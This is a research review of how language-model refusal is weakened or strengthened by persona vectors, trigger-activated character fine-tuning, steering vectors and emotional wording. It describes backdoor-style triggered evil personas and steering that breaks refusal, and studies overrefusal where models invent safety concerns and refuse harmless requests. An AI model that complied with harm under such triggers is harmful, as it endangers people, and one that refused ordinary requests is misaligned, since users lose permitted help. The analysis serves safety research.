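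The team took 500 harmful tasks, rewrote each into a harmless one on the same topic, and gave the model an answer that carried out the task. With the default persona, the preference vector scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. When a prompt told the model to be an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. The vector comes only from the assistant's choices, yet under the evil persona it gives higher scores to the tasks an evil character would like.

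A change in the prompt's wording could in principle cause such a reversal, so Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a model that only encodes text. That probe's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. A persona that claimed to be conscious also reduced the gap in Gemma without reversing it.

The reversal is less clear at the end of the user's request, where the model decides whether to refuse. There, the evil persona brought the gap close to zero but did not make harmful tasks score higher. Qwen-3.5-122B showed the same narrowing at both positions. An evil persona may therefore remove most of the model's aversion to a harmful request before it replies, and make the model prefer harm only once it has started a harmful answer. Removing the aversion could be enough to weaken refusal.

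Steering Gemma by adding the preference vector, without any persona, raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, with no more than 4% of the output incoherent. Subtracting the vector made the model invent safety concerns and refuse some harmless requests. The test used only 20 prompts, but the pattern resembles the general shift in readiness that Sun and colleagues found for arousal.

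The same vector also separates true statements from false ones, and this separation reverses too when Gemma plays a compulsive liar. If refusal draws on a broad representation of good and bad, that representation may track what is good for the current character. However, steering with the vector had no comparable effect in Qwen. A probe trained on Qwen's default assistant also failed to predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, so characters created by training may not share the assistant's representation of value.

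### Characters added by training

For *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in a character that was evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. Before the training, at most 1% of 100 malicious requests, framed to suit the character, got usable harmful content. Afterwards, between 45% and 81% did.

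The character can also stay hidden until a prompt includes a trigger phrase. In another version, the team trained the models on 500 examples that began with the trigger and had in-character answers, plus 500 with no trigger and normal answers. Without the trigger, the models still refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests, so a developer who tested only plain harmful requests would find nothing wrong. With the trigger and a suitable framing, attacks succeeded 44% to 95% of the time.

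Earlier methods that trained models to comply after a trigger scored 0% on the same test. The models' answers began by agreeing but then gave nothing usable. This is further evidence that the first words of a reply don't determine the rest, and that a persona can change more than how a reply begins.

It is less certain that the specific character matters. Models trained to make things up were almost as vulnerable as those trained to be evil, although inventing facts has little to do with wanting to cause harm. Any move away from the default assistant persona may be enough to weaken refusal, or this kind of fine-tuning may weaken it whatever the character. Su and colleagues compare the attacked models with the originals. Also comparing them with a model fine-tuned on a kind or cheerful character would help to separate these explanations.

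Su and colleagues also measured the evil persona vector in Qwen. It was strongly active when a framed attack succeeded and near its normal level when a plain malicious request failed. They call this evidence correlational, and the two groups of prompts differ in wording as well as outcome. Ablating the vector during an otherwise successful attack would test whether the evil persona causes the model to stop refusing.

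## Why does steering tone or personality weaken or strengthen refusal?

Su and colleagues set out to break refusal, but developers also change a model's behavior for ordinary reasons, such as to make a companion app friendlier or an assistant less flattering or more concise. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for harmless aims like these can make a model easier to jailbreak.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited this side effect in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for nine traits, none of them explicitly about refusing, including openness, sycophancy, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. For each trait, they ran the model on multiple-choice questions, once with the answer letter that showed the trait and once with the opposite letter, and averaged the difference in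 activations at that letter.

The team then steered the models while they answered JailbreakBench's harmful requests. The requests appeared either plainly or inside one of two simple prompt templates, called A and B here. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Most of the large changes occurred only with a template. On plain requests the rate usually changed by less than 15 points, so a developer who tested a steered model only on plain requests could miss most of the problem. Incoherent text probably doesn't explain the changes, because the judge excluded incomprehensible answers, which were rare.

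A trait's meaning did not reliably predict whether steering toward it would help or hinder attacks. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering away from a trait had roughly the opposite effect.

Refusals of harmless requests also changed. In the Qwen models, steering toward self-awareness reduced them, and steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. Steering toward these two traits therefore seems to change the model's general readiness to refuse, as arousal steering did.

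### Predicting the damage from a cosine

Li and colleagues suspected that the vectors overlapped with the refusal direction. To test this, they summarized each vector's effect on safety as the average change in attack success rate (ASR) per unit of steering strength:

slope = [ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5] / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line that predicts this slope from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction r:

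slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r) + ε

Here γ₀ is the expected slope for a vector at right angles to the refusal direction, γ₁ is how much the slope changes per unit of cosine, and ε is the error. R² usually summarizes the fit. It is the share of the variation in slope between vectors that the line accounts for.

| Model | γ₁, template A | R², template A | R², template B | R², plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
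| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | −36.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −125.2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −180.7 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −193.4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the largest model under template A, a cosine 0.1 lower went with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength. The main text reports only template A, where the linear fit is strong in five models and absent in the smallest. The appendix reports the other conditions, and there the smallest model also shows a good fit under template B. Under template A, its success rate changed by only 1.4 points on average, so there was almost no variation to predict from the cosine.

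These fits use only nine vectors per model, and none were held out to test the line. The cosines also fall into two groups, one toward refusal and the other away from it. Two well-separated groups can produce a high R² even if the cosine is a poor predictor of differences within each group.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, because γ₁ grows with size. In the Qwen family this holds under both templates but not for plain requests, where γ₁ stays between −20 and −29. The comparison also ignores how long the vectors are. Steering at strength m moves the activation along refusal by

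m ‖v‖ cos(v, r)

where ‖v‖ is the vector's length. If larger models have longer vectors relative to the normal gap between refusing and complying, γ₁ will grow even if the models are no more sensitive.

### Removing the part that overlaps with refusal

If the overlap causes the change in safety, removing it from the vector should restore the original attack success rate. The team rescaled r to length one and steered with

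v′ = v − (v · r) r

This edits only the vector, so the model's own refusal signal stays in place. Every edited vector has a cosine of zero with the refusal direction, so the fitted line would predict the same slope, γ₀, for all of them.

Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, the typical change in attack success shrank by 15% to 25% in five models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. In Qwen 14B under template A, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Li and colleagues reasonably call this causal evidence that the refusal component produces part of the effect, but at least three quarters of the effect comes from something else.

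A cosine can predict an effect without causing it, so it can predict 85% or more of the variation even when removing the overlap achieves little. Suppose refusal depends equally on five directions, and any trait vector that leans away from one leans equally away from the others. The cosine with any one direction would then predict the effect almost perfectly, but removing the overlap with that direction would eliminate only a fifth of the effect.

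Two members of the team, Li and Kasneci, later searched for a better direction to remove. They start with a random direction and adjust it. The aim is that removing it from the trait vector leaves the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered one to use refusal words in the first four tokens of its reply to a harmful request. Two constraints preserve the vector's effect on the trait and prevent extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven test conditions.

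| Model | No steering | Trait vector | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 15% in Llama and 45% in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The edited vectors had 88% to 113% of their original effect on the traits, averaged within each model. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions ended up at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Keeping them that low depended on the constraint. In a test on Llama, dropping it raised these refusals by 13 points, and dropping both constraints raised them by 50.

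Li and Kasneci conclude that a trait vector contains a separable part that damages safety. The results below the unsteered rate suggest something slightly different, because removing only a harmful part should return a model to normal, not make it safer. Suppose a vector moves the activation 1 unit along a trait and 0.1 units away from refusal. Removing a direction that is mostly refusal, with a little of the trait mixed in, can leave a vector that moves the activation 0.94 units along the trait and 0.19 units toward refusal. The optimizer may have found edits of this kind. The experiment shows that a model can display these traits without losing safety, which is what a developer needs to know, but it doesn't establish that the original vector reduced safety through the learned direction.

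There is some evidence that steering different traits affects refusal through a shared cause. The directions learned for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. Removing the average of three of these directions from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B reduced the vector's effect on attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. Before that removal, the vector had raised the model's sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale. A vector that only shortened answers also raised attack success, by 8 points. So steering can weaken a model's refusals without making it noticeably more agreeable.

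### A small overlap, or an effect after refusal?

One explanation is that the direction used to steer tone or personality overlaps slightly with the refusal direction, and strong steering turns this small overlap into a large effect. If so, steering the opposite way should reverse the effect, refusals of harmful and harmless requests should rise or fall together, and removing the overlap should remove the effect.

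Steering may instead change how later layers use the refusal signal without changing the signal itself, as Zhong and Li propose for their compliance vector. If so, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction should be a poor predictor of how refusal changes, removing their overlap should make little difference, and the refusal signal should stay high even when the model complies.

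The audit's results don't fully fit either account. Reversing the push roughly reversed the effect, refusals of harmless requests changed as expected, and the cosine predicted the changes well, all of which support overlap. But removing the overlap restored only a small part of the lost safety. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers turn the rest of the push into a change along the refusal direction. A single cosine at the steering layer can't capture either form of overlap.

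Not every result fits the regression, either. Steering toward excitement changed Llama's refusals substantially, even though the arousal axis is almost at right angles to the refusal direction. The nine traits may all affect refusal in a similar way, while emotion may affect it differently.

*Steering Externalities* finds that harmless steering makes refusal words less likely at the very start of a reply and moves the model's internal representation of harmful requests toward the region where harmless ones usually lie. This shift suggests that steering changes how the model interprets the request, which seems to count against an effect that occurs only after refusal. However, the paper measures the shift once the model has committed to a reply. A model that has begun to comply might look as if it were answering a harmless request simply because of what it has already written.

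### Does any strong push disturb refusal?

Perhaps the trait hardly matters because refusal is easy to disrupt. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in a random direction could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%, and says that harmless sparse autoencoder features can do comparable damage. According to a forum post about the work, even vectors for "brand identity" or "Portugal" can break refusal. The post adds that it is hard to predict which vector will work on which request, and that correlation with the refusal direction doesn't simply explain the effect.

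A random direction should have almost no overlap with refusal, so overlap alone doesn't easily explain these results. But the baseline compliance rate was 0%, so steering could only raise it, even if half of all random directions would strengthen refusal in a model that sometimes complied. Sun and colleagues' unsteered model did answer some harmful requests, and they found that random directions hardly changed its refusal rate. Differences in steering strength could also explain some of the gap between the studies.

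Steering a model in both directions along the same vector helps distinguish a directional effect from general disruption, which should weaken refusal either way. In one of the attacks that Li and Kasneci used, steering Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 1.5 raised attack success by 19.6 points and steering it at −1.5 lowered it by 17.1, which is consistent with a directional effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same strengths raised attack success by 29.9 and 23.6 points, so general disruption probably contributes in that model.

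At a strength of 1, the trait vectors also lowered Llama's score on a test of grade-school mathematics by 5.6 to 6.8 points. Removing the learned direction brought attack success nearly back to normal but left the mathematics score 6.2 to 7.2 points down. Because refusal recovered without mathematics, its loss at this strength was at least partly specific and not only a symptom of general damage.

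The audit's check for general damage is less convincing. Li and colleagues report that steering barely changed knowledge scores, but on one of their two tests, each of the four Qwen models had the same score, to one decimal place, under every vector and strength listed. That is surprising for an intervention strong enough to change a model's refusals by tens of points. The steering may have had no effect in that test for a technical reason.

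Steering strongly in any direction can probably weaken refusal somewhat, but this can't explain why some traits made models much safer. Those safety gains must depend on the vector's direction.

### Training a model to be warm

Developers usually change a model's tone or personality through training or instructions instead of steering. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested training on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, with more empathy and informal language but the same content. They then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies.

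Training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Models trained on cold, terse versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors.

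However, the warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, about as often as the original models did. Warmth training therefore made models more sycophantic but not noticeably more likely to comply with harmful requests. Steering with a sycophancy vector can have the opposite effect, increasing harmful compliance while barely changing sycophancy. This is further evidence against the simple idea that models stop refusing because they have become more sycophantic.

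This result calls for caution because Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in the training data. Refusals were one of six kinds of conversation they sampled equally, to avoid accidentally teaching the models to stop refusing. The models therefore learned to refuse warmly. A developer who trained only on friendly, helpful answers might get a different result. Su and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary questions answered in a sycophantic character weakened refusal. AdvBench may also be too easy a test, since the largest changes in the steering audit appeared only when a prompt template put the model under pressure.

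Refusals of ordinary questions did change, but not consistently. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), counts the answers that contained a refusal phrase, out of about 44,700 per model. The totals below combine the counts from its four sets of questions.

| Model | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 947 | 233 | Not tested |
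| Llama-3.1-70B | 902 | 208 | 871 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 306 | 304 | 201 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 124 | Not tested |
| Mistral-Small | 177 | 559 | Not tested |

The fall in refusals in the two Llama models comes mostly from medical questions, where refusals dropped from 708 to 56 in the smaller model and from 633 to 50 in the larger. The cold version of the larger model refused 710 medical questions, so the drop is specific to warmth. Perhaps a warmer Llama is more willing to discuss someone's illness. But the count is based on a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", which may miss refusals that a warm model words in a friendlier way, and which also picks up admissions of ignorance. Refusals tripled in Mistral-Small, so warmth doesn't always make models refuse less.

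### Splitting a mixed vector into parts

Knowing what a steering vector contains would help an engineer who wants it to make a model friendlier without affecting refusal. Li and Kasneci's method can remove a damaging direction, but it doesn't identify the concept that direction represents. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tries to split a vector into parts that a person can name.

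A difference in means keeps only the average difference between activations from two sets of texts. Hiramatsu and colleagues keep the individual differences by matching each activation from one set with the most similar activation from the other and subtracting. This cancels much of what comes from the particular word and leaves more of the difference in context. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 16 features, about four of which are active at a time, and it can only add features, not subtract them, to reconstruct each difference. To name each feature, they steer the model with it and have a language model describe how the answers changed.

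In one test, researchers took a vector for the difference between medical research questions and everyday instructions and split it into parts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the parts included cell biology, treatments, diseases, and framing things as research findings. The researchers then measured how similar a vector's effects were across prompts, where 1 means identical. The original medical vectors scored 0.14 to 0.21 across two models and two layers, while the parts averaged 0.33 to 0.46. A second dataset gave similar results except in one setting, where the original vector was already unusually narrow.

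Some of that improvement comes from selection, since the team discarded features that were hard to interpret or whose effects didn't match their description. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences produced part of the gain, but in most settings not all of it. The team also claims only that steering with the parts has distinguishable effects, not that the parts are at right angles to each other, so removing one could still weaken another.

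Nobody seems to have applied this method to a vector for warmth, openness or cheerfulness. If a warmth vector split into, say, informality, reassurance and reluctance to contradict the user, a researcher could steer with each part alone and see which lowered refusals. If every part lowered them a little, the loss of safety would be much harder to separate from the warmth.

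## Why do models refuse harmless requests that are emotional or sound harmful?

Steering and fine-tuning can cause refusals by changing the model, but a user's wording can also cause them. A model may refuse a harmless request because it contains a dangerous-sounding word or because the user is upset.

### Harmless wording in harmful training examples

Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. It includes "Can you help me" and "create a video", so training may link those phrases to refusal along with the deceit. The paper calls such phrases refusal triggers.

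To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded each result in three stages, moving progressively further from the original. The team trained a version of Llama 3 without refusal training to refuse the original harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. Afterwards, it refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the most distant rewordings, up from 4% and 2%.

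Refusals therefore spread to harmless requests, especially those worded like the training data. But specific phrases can't be the whole explanation, because this kind of training also made the model refuse 96% of grade-school math problems.

Xue and colleagues propose training the model to answer harmless requests built from the triggers. Replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 of these requests cut refusals of the mathematics problems to 1%, and refusals of OR-Bench's hard subset from nearly 100% to 59%. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 1% to 8% on one test and by 2 to 3 percentage points on two others. The model had refused only 17% of the OR-Bench subset before training, so the paper's own table contradicts its claim that the method brings overrefusal below the original level.

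Emotional wording could become a trigger for refusal in the same way. Li and colleagues studied how models phrase refusals and found the most empathy and apology in refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm. If training examples pair such refusals with requests full of distress, a model might learn to associate "I feel overwhelmed" with refusing, though neither team tested this.

### Removing overrefusal with a vector

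In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce overrefusal without retraining. They computed a false-refusal vector, w, as the difference in mean activations between harmless requests that sound harmful and ordinary harmless requests. Ablating w in Llama 2 7B made the model answer every request in their OR-Bench test, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, so w evidently contains much of what causes ordinary refusals.

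Their solution is to remove the overlap with the refusal direction before ablating. With v as the refusal direction at length one,

w′ = w − λ (w · v) v

A λ of 1 removes all the overlap, and a smaller λ leaves some in place. At λ = 1, the model answered 65.6% of the OR-Bench requests, up from 14.8%, and complied with only 3.1% of harmful ones. It explained how to "kill the lights" in a room, which it had previously refused as violent, but still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At λ = 0.8, it responded to the fish request but warned that cutting off the heads could harm the fish's health, and at λ = 0.6 it gave the instructions.

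In four other models, the method raised compliance on OR-Bench by 13 to 26 points. On OKTest, compliance changed by at most six points in all five models. Wang and colleagues built the vector from OR-Bench requests, so much of the improvement may be specific to that style of request.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) suggest in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that models may refuse harmless requests because the direction for overrefusal depends on the task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. In the middle layers, activations clustered by task, and refused requests lay close to answered requests for the same task. The average overrefusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the refusal direction. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because both directions were calculated by subtracting activations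 for the same set of answered requests.

Ablating the refusal direction reduced overrefusal from 55% to 25%, but also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Steering with a separate correction for each task eliminated overrefusal and preserved more refusals of harmful requests, but these still fell to 30%, a large loss of safety. The evidence for separate directions is thin, because all 48 overrefusals in the main data came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis.

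### Prompts that mention race or religion

Mentioning a type of person can also cause overrefusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, on 16 open models. The three tasks, each worded nine ways, were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is.

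Refusal rates depended most on the model, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, they ranged from 0% to 87% across models. The average refusal rate was 14.7% for that task and 1.4% for the logic task. Across personas, the average ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. It was also high for a White person, at 12.3%, so the models may be reacting to the mention of race more than to a particular group.

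These personas differ from the characters in role-play attacks. The logic prompts, for example, ask how a Black person would classify a pair of sentences, so the model doesn't have to play a character. The effect is more like that of a dangerous-sounding word than that of a change in the model's own persona.

Despite its low rank, wording has a large effect in some models. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the offensiveness prompts overall, but 52% of those that let it answer freely instead of only with a label. These were about a third of the prompts, so they account for nearly all of its refusals.

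### Adding distress to a request

*EmoRSS* tested whether a user's distress makes overrefusal worse. It took 512 requests, half of them harmless, and made a calm and a distressed version of each by adding a short statement before the request. The calm statement might be "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced." and the distressed one "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed." It used half of the requests to develop a correction and the other half to test it.

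| Model | Harmless requests refused, calm | Harmless requests refused, distressed | Harmful requests answered, calm | Harmful requests answered, distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.23% | 21.35% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.73% | 22.92% | 0% | 0.52% |

The test half has only 128 harmless requests. Llama refused 22 of them after a calm statement and 25 after a distressed one, while Qwen refused 8 and 27 (counts calculated from the refusal rates for each source). Llama's increase of three requests could easily be chance. The study also didn't test the requests without a preceding statement, so it shows how distress affects refusal compared with calm, but not compared with an ordinary request.

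The harmless requests were already borderline, drawn from XSTest, OR-Bench and the harmless half of JailbreakBench. In one example, a user asked Qwen for a story whose main character uses heroin. Qwen wrote the story after a calm statement, but after "I feel powerful anxiety" it refused and suggested seeing a healthcare professional. The study therefore doesn't show that distress would make a model refuse an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

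The heroin example also suggests that distress can be relevant, since a very anxious person who asks about heroin may be at more risk than a calm one, even if the request is for fiction. Some of the added refusals could come from a judgement about the user's safety and have little to do with mood.

### Measuring and reversing the shift

To find out what distress changes inside the model, the team trained a probe at each layer to predict from the last token of a calm prompt whether the model would refuse. They chose the layer where the probe worked best, 22 in Llama and 25 in Qwen, and took the probe's direction w, scaled to length one. For each pair of prompts they then calculated

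shift = w · (h_distressed − h_calm) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of calm prompts along w. Distress moved harmless requests toward refusal by 0.16 in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen. Harmful requests hardly moved, at −0.04 and +0.01.

These shifts are small. About half of the prompts were harmful, so the refused and answered groups can be at most about two standard deviations apart, and a shift of 0.2 is roughly a tenth of that maximum. It is also unclear whether w represents refusal or harm. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered most of the harmless ones, so a probe could predict refusal well just by detecting harm. If w represents harm, distress makes a harmless request register as slightly more harmful.

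The correction, also called EmoRSS, works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder at the chosen layer and select the 32 of its 16,384 features whose directions align most closely with w, in either sense. These span what the team calls the refusal subspace.
2. Average the change in those 32 features from calm to distressed prompts.
3. Convert the average change back into a vector d in the model's activation space.
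4. When a new request arrives, subtract a multiple of d at the last token of the prompt: h′ = h − ρd.

With ρ = 1, the correction subtracts the full estimated shift. It lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests written in a distressed tone from 22.92% to 18.75%, undoing about a quarter of the increase. A control that used 32 random features lowered the rate to 21.35%. In Llama, the correction changed the number of refusals by about one.

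Most of the measured effect therefore lies outside this estimated shift. The team reports that the 32 features carry only 59% of the shift along w in Qwen and 30% in Llama. The correction also acts at one layer and one token, so later layers can still detect the distress from the preamble's words.

### Comparison with other fixes

For their main results, the team set ρ to 20 in Llama and 10 in Qwen. At these strengths, the correction goes well beyond cancelling the estimated shift. In Llama, it also cut refusals of calm harmless requests from 18.23% to 4.17%, so it reduces overrefusal generally in that model. In Qwen, the refusal rate for calm requests stayed about the same, though it was already low.

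The table compares EmoRSS with other methods on distressed requests. Self-CD and AdaCD adjust word probabilities as the model writes, and SCANS steers activations related to refusal. In neutral rewriting, the model restates each request without emotion and then answers the new version.

| Method | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
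|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.35% | 0% | 22.92% | 0.52% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 15.10% | 2.60% | 41.15% | 0.52% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 26.04% | 3.65% | 11.46% | 2.08% |
| False-refusal vector ablated | 13.54% | 1.04% | 15.10% | 3.12% |
| SCANS | 10.94% | 4.69% | 15.62% | 3.12% |
| AdaCD | 8.33% | 4.69% | 10.94% | 1.04% |
| Self-CD | 4.69% | 31.77% | 2.60% | 18.23% |
| Neutral rewriting | 12.50% | 0% | 3.64% | 7.81% |
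| EmoRSS | 7.29% | 0% | 7.29% | 2.08% |

EmoRSS produced the fewest refusals of harmless requests among the methods that kept harmful answers below 5% in both models, but its margin over AdaCD in Llama is only one or two requests. The comparison also favours EmoRSS, because the team built it from distressed requests and used them to choose its strength, but ran most of the rival methods with their published settings. The baseline that ablates the refusal direction looks faulty, because it made Llama refuse more harmless requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that this ablation nearly stops refusals.

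Rewriting requests in a neutral form worked well on harmless requests in Qwen, but it also made the model answer harmful requests more often. EmoRSS lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 65.0% to 61.5%.

### Sympathy that looks like refusal

The team defined a refusal as a reply without a substantive answer, but identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" near the start. This search would count a reply that begins "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then answers the question, and would usually miss one that only offers comfort. Distressed users are likely to receive that kind of apology, so the search could show a rise in refusals even if the model answered just as many requests.

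A second measurement suggests that the phrase search counted some of Qwen's answers as refusals. A judge sorted the replies to the 128 distressed harmless requests into direct answers, empathetic answers, explicit refusals and empathetic deflections, which offer comfort without answering. For Llama, the judge found 25 explicit refusals, the same number as the phrase search. For Qwen, it found 8 explicit refusals and 10 deflections, so 18 requests went unanswered. The phrase search had counted 27 refusals for Qwen, so at least 9 of those replies were answers by the judge's classification.

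The phrase search also counted 8 refusals in Qwen's replies to calm users. The team didn't have the judge sort those replies, so the true increase is unknown. Distress may have added few explicit refusals, and much of the apparent fourfold increase could be deflections and sympathetic openings.

Deflection became more common when the distress was part of the request instead of coming before it. The team had Qwen rewrite the requests this way and kept 124 harmless ones.

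| Model | Where the distress appears | Explicit refusals | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before the request | 25 of 128 | 5 of 128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Within the request | 7 of 124 | 34 of 124 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before the request | 8 of 128 | 10 of 128 |
| Qwen3-8B | Within the request | 2 of 124 | 36 of 124 |

On the woven requests, EmoRSS reduced explicit refusals from 7 to 2 in Llama and from 2 to 1 in Qwen. Deflections barely changed, from 34 to 33 in Llama and from 36 to 31 in Qwen. Deflecting therefore seems to be a different behaviour from refusing and to depend little on the 32 refusal features. However, the team checked whether the rewritten requests expressed distress, but apparently not whether the original question was still clear, so comfort may sometimes have been a reasonable reply.

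Developers may also design models to deflect. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) reports that some major systems are built to answer high-risk questions from people in crisis with blanket refusals or standard hotline referrals. A model trained this way could deflect because it has learned a policy about distressed users, not because its representation of emotion overlaps with its representation of refusal.

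Whether deflection should count as refusal depends on the purpose of counting. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) include it in *Beyond the Single Turn* because they define refusal as any failure to engage with a request in the way its context calls for. They surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about cases of refusal. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint.

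Refusal counts can miss other failures too. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on 718 crisis conversations written by clinicians and counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still left out a step the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service.

Some answers also became less sympathetic when the team applied EmoRSS at full strength. By the judge's labels, 18 of Qwen's 61 empathetic answers and 9 of Llama's 30 became direct. EmoRSS pushes against features chosen for their alignment with refusal, so this could mean that refusal and sympathy share features. But the team doesn't report the same labels for a random push of equal strength, which might have had the same effect.

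### The conflict with the arousal results

In *EmoRSS*, models refused distressed users more often than calm ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Sun and colleagues' finding that models refuse less when steered toward high arousal and more when steered toward calm, since distress is high in arousal.

One possible explanation is that the user's emotion can differ from the emotion in the model's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the two separately. A statement of distress describes the user, while steering every token along the arousal axis also changes the tone of the model's reply. A model might respond soothingly to an agitated user, in which case distress in the prompt and steering toward calm would both make the reply calmer. Measuring where the distressed and calm prompts fall along the arousal axis just before the reply would test this, but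 *EmoRSS* doesn't report that measurement.

Distress is also unpleasant, and the calm statements in the study were mildly pleasant, so each pair of prompts differs in both valence and arousal. Unpleasantness could raise refusals by more than arousal lowers them. This seems the more likely explanation, because Sun and colleagues' gloomy statements, which were unpleasant but low in arousal, also increased refusals. Valence steering had its clearest effect on XSTest, where Qwen's refusals also rose most after distressed statements, from 1 to 9 out of 32.

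The conflict between these results may also be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Llama, the model in which arousal steering had the strongest effect, refused only three more requests after distressed statements, and the size of Qwen's increase depends heavily on how one counts apologies.

A better experiment would put excited, contented, distressed and gloomy statements before the same requests, include a version with no statement, and have a judge classify all the replies. If the user's arousal reduces refusals, excited and distressed users should be refused less often than contented and gloomy ones. If unpleasantness increases refusals, distressed and gloomy users should be refused most often.
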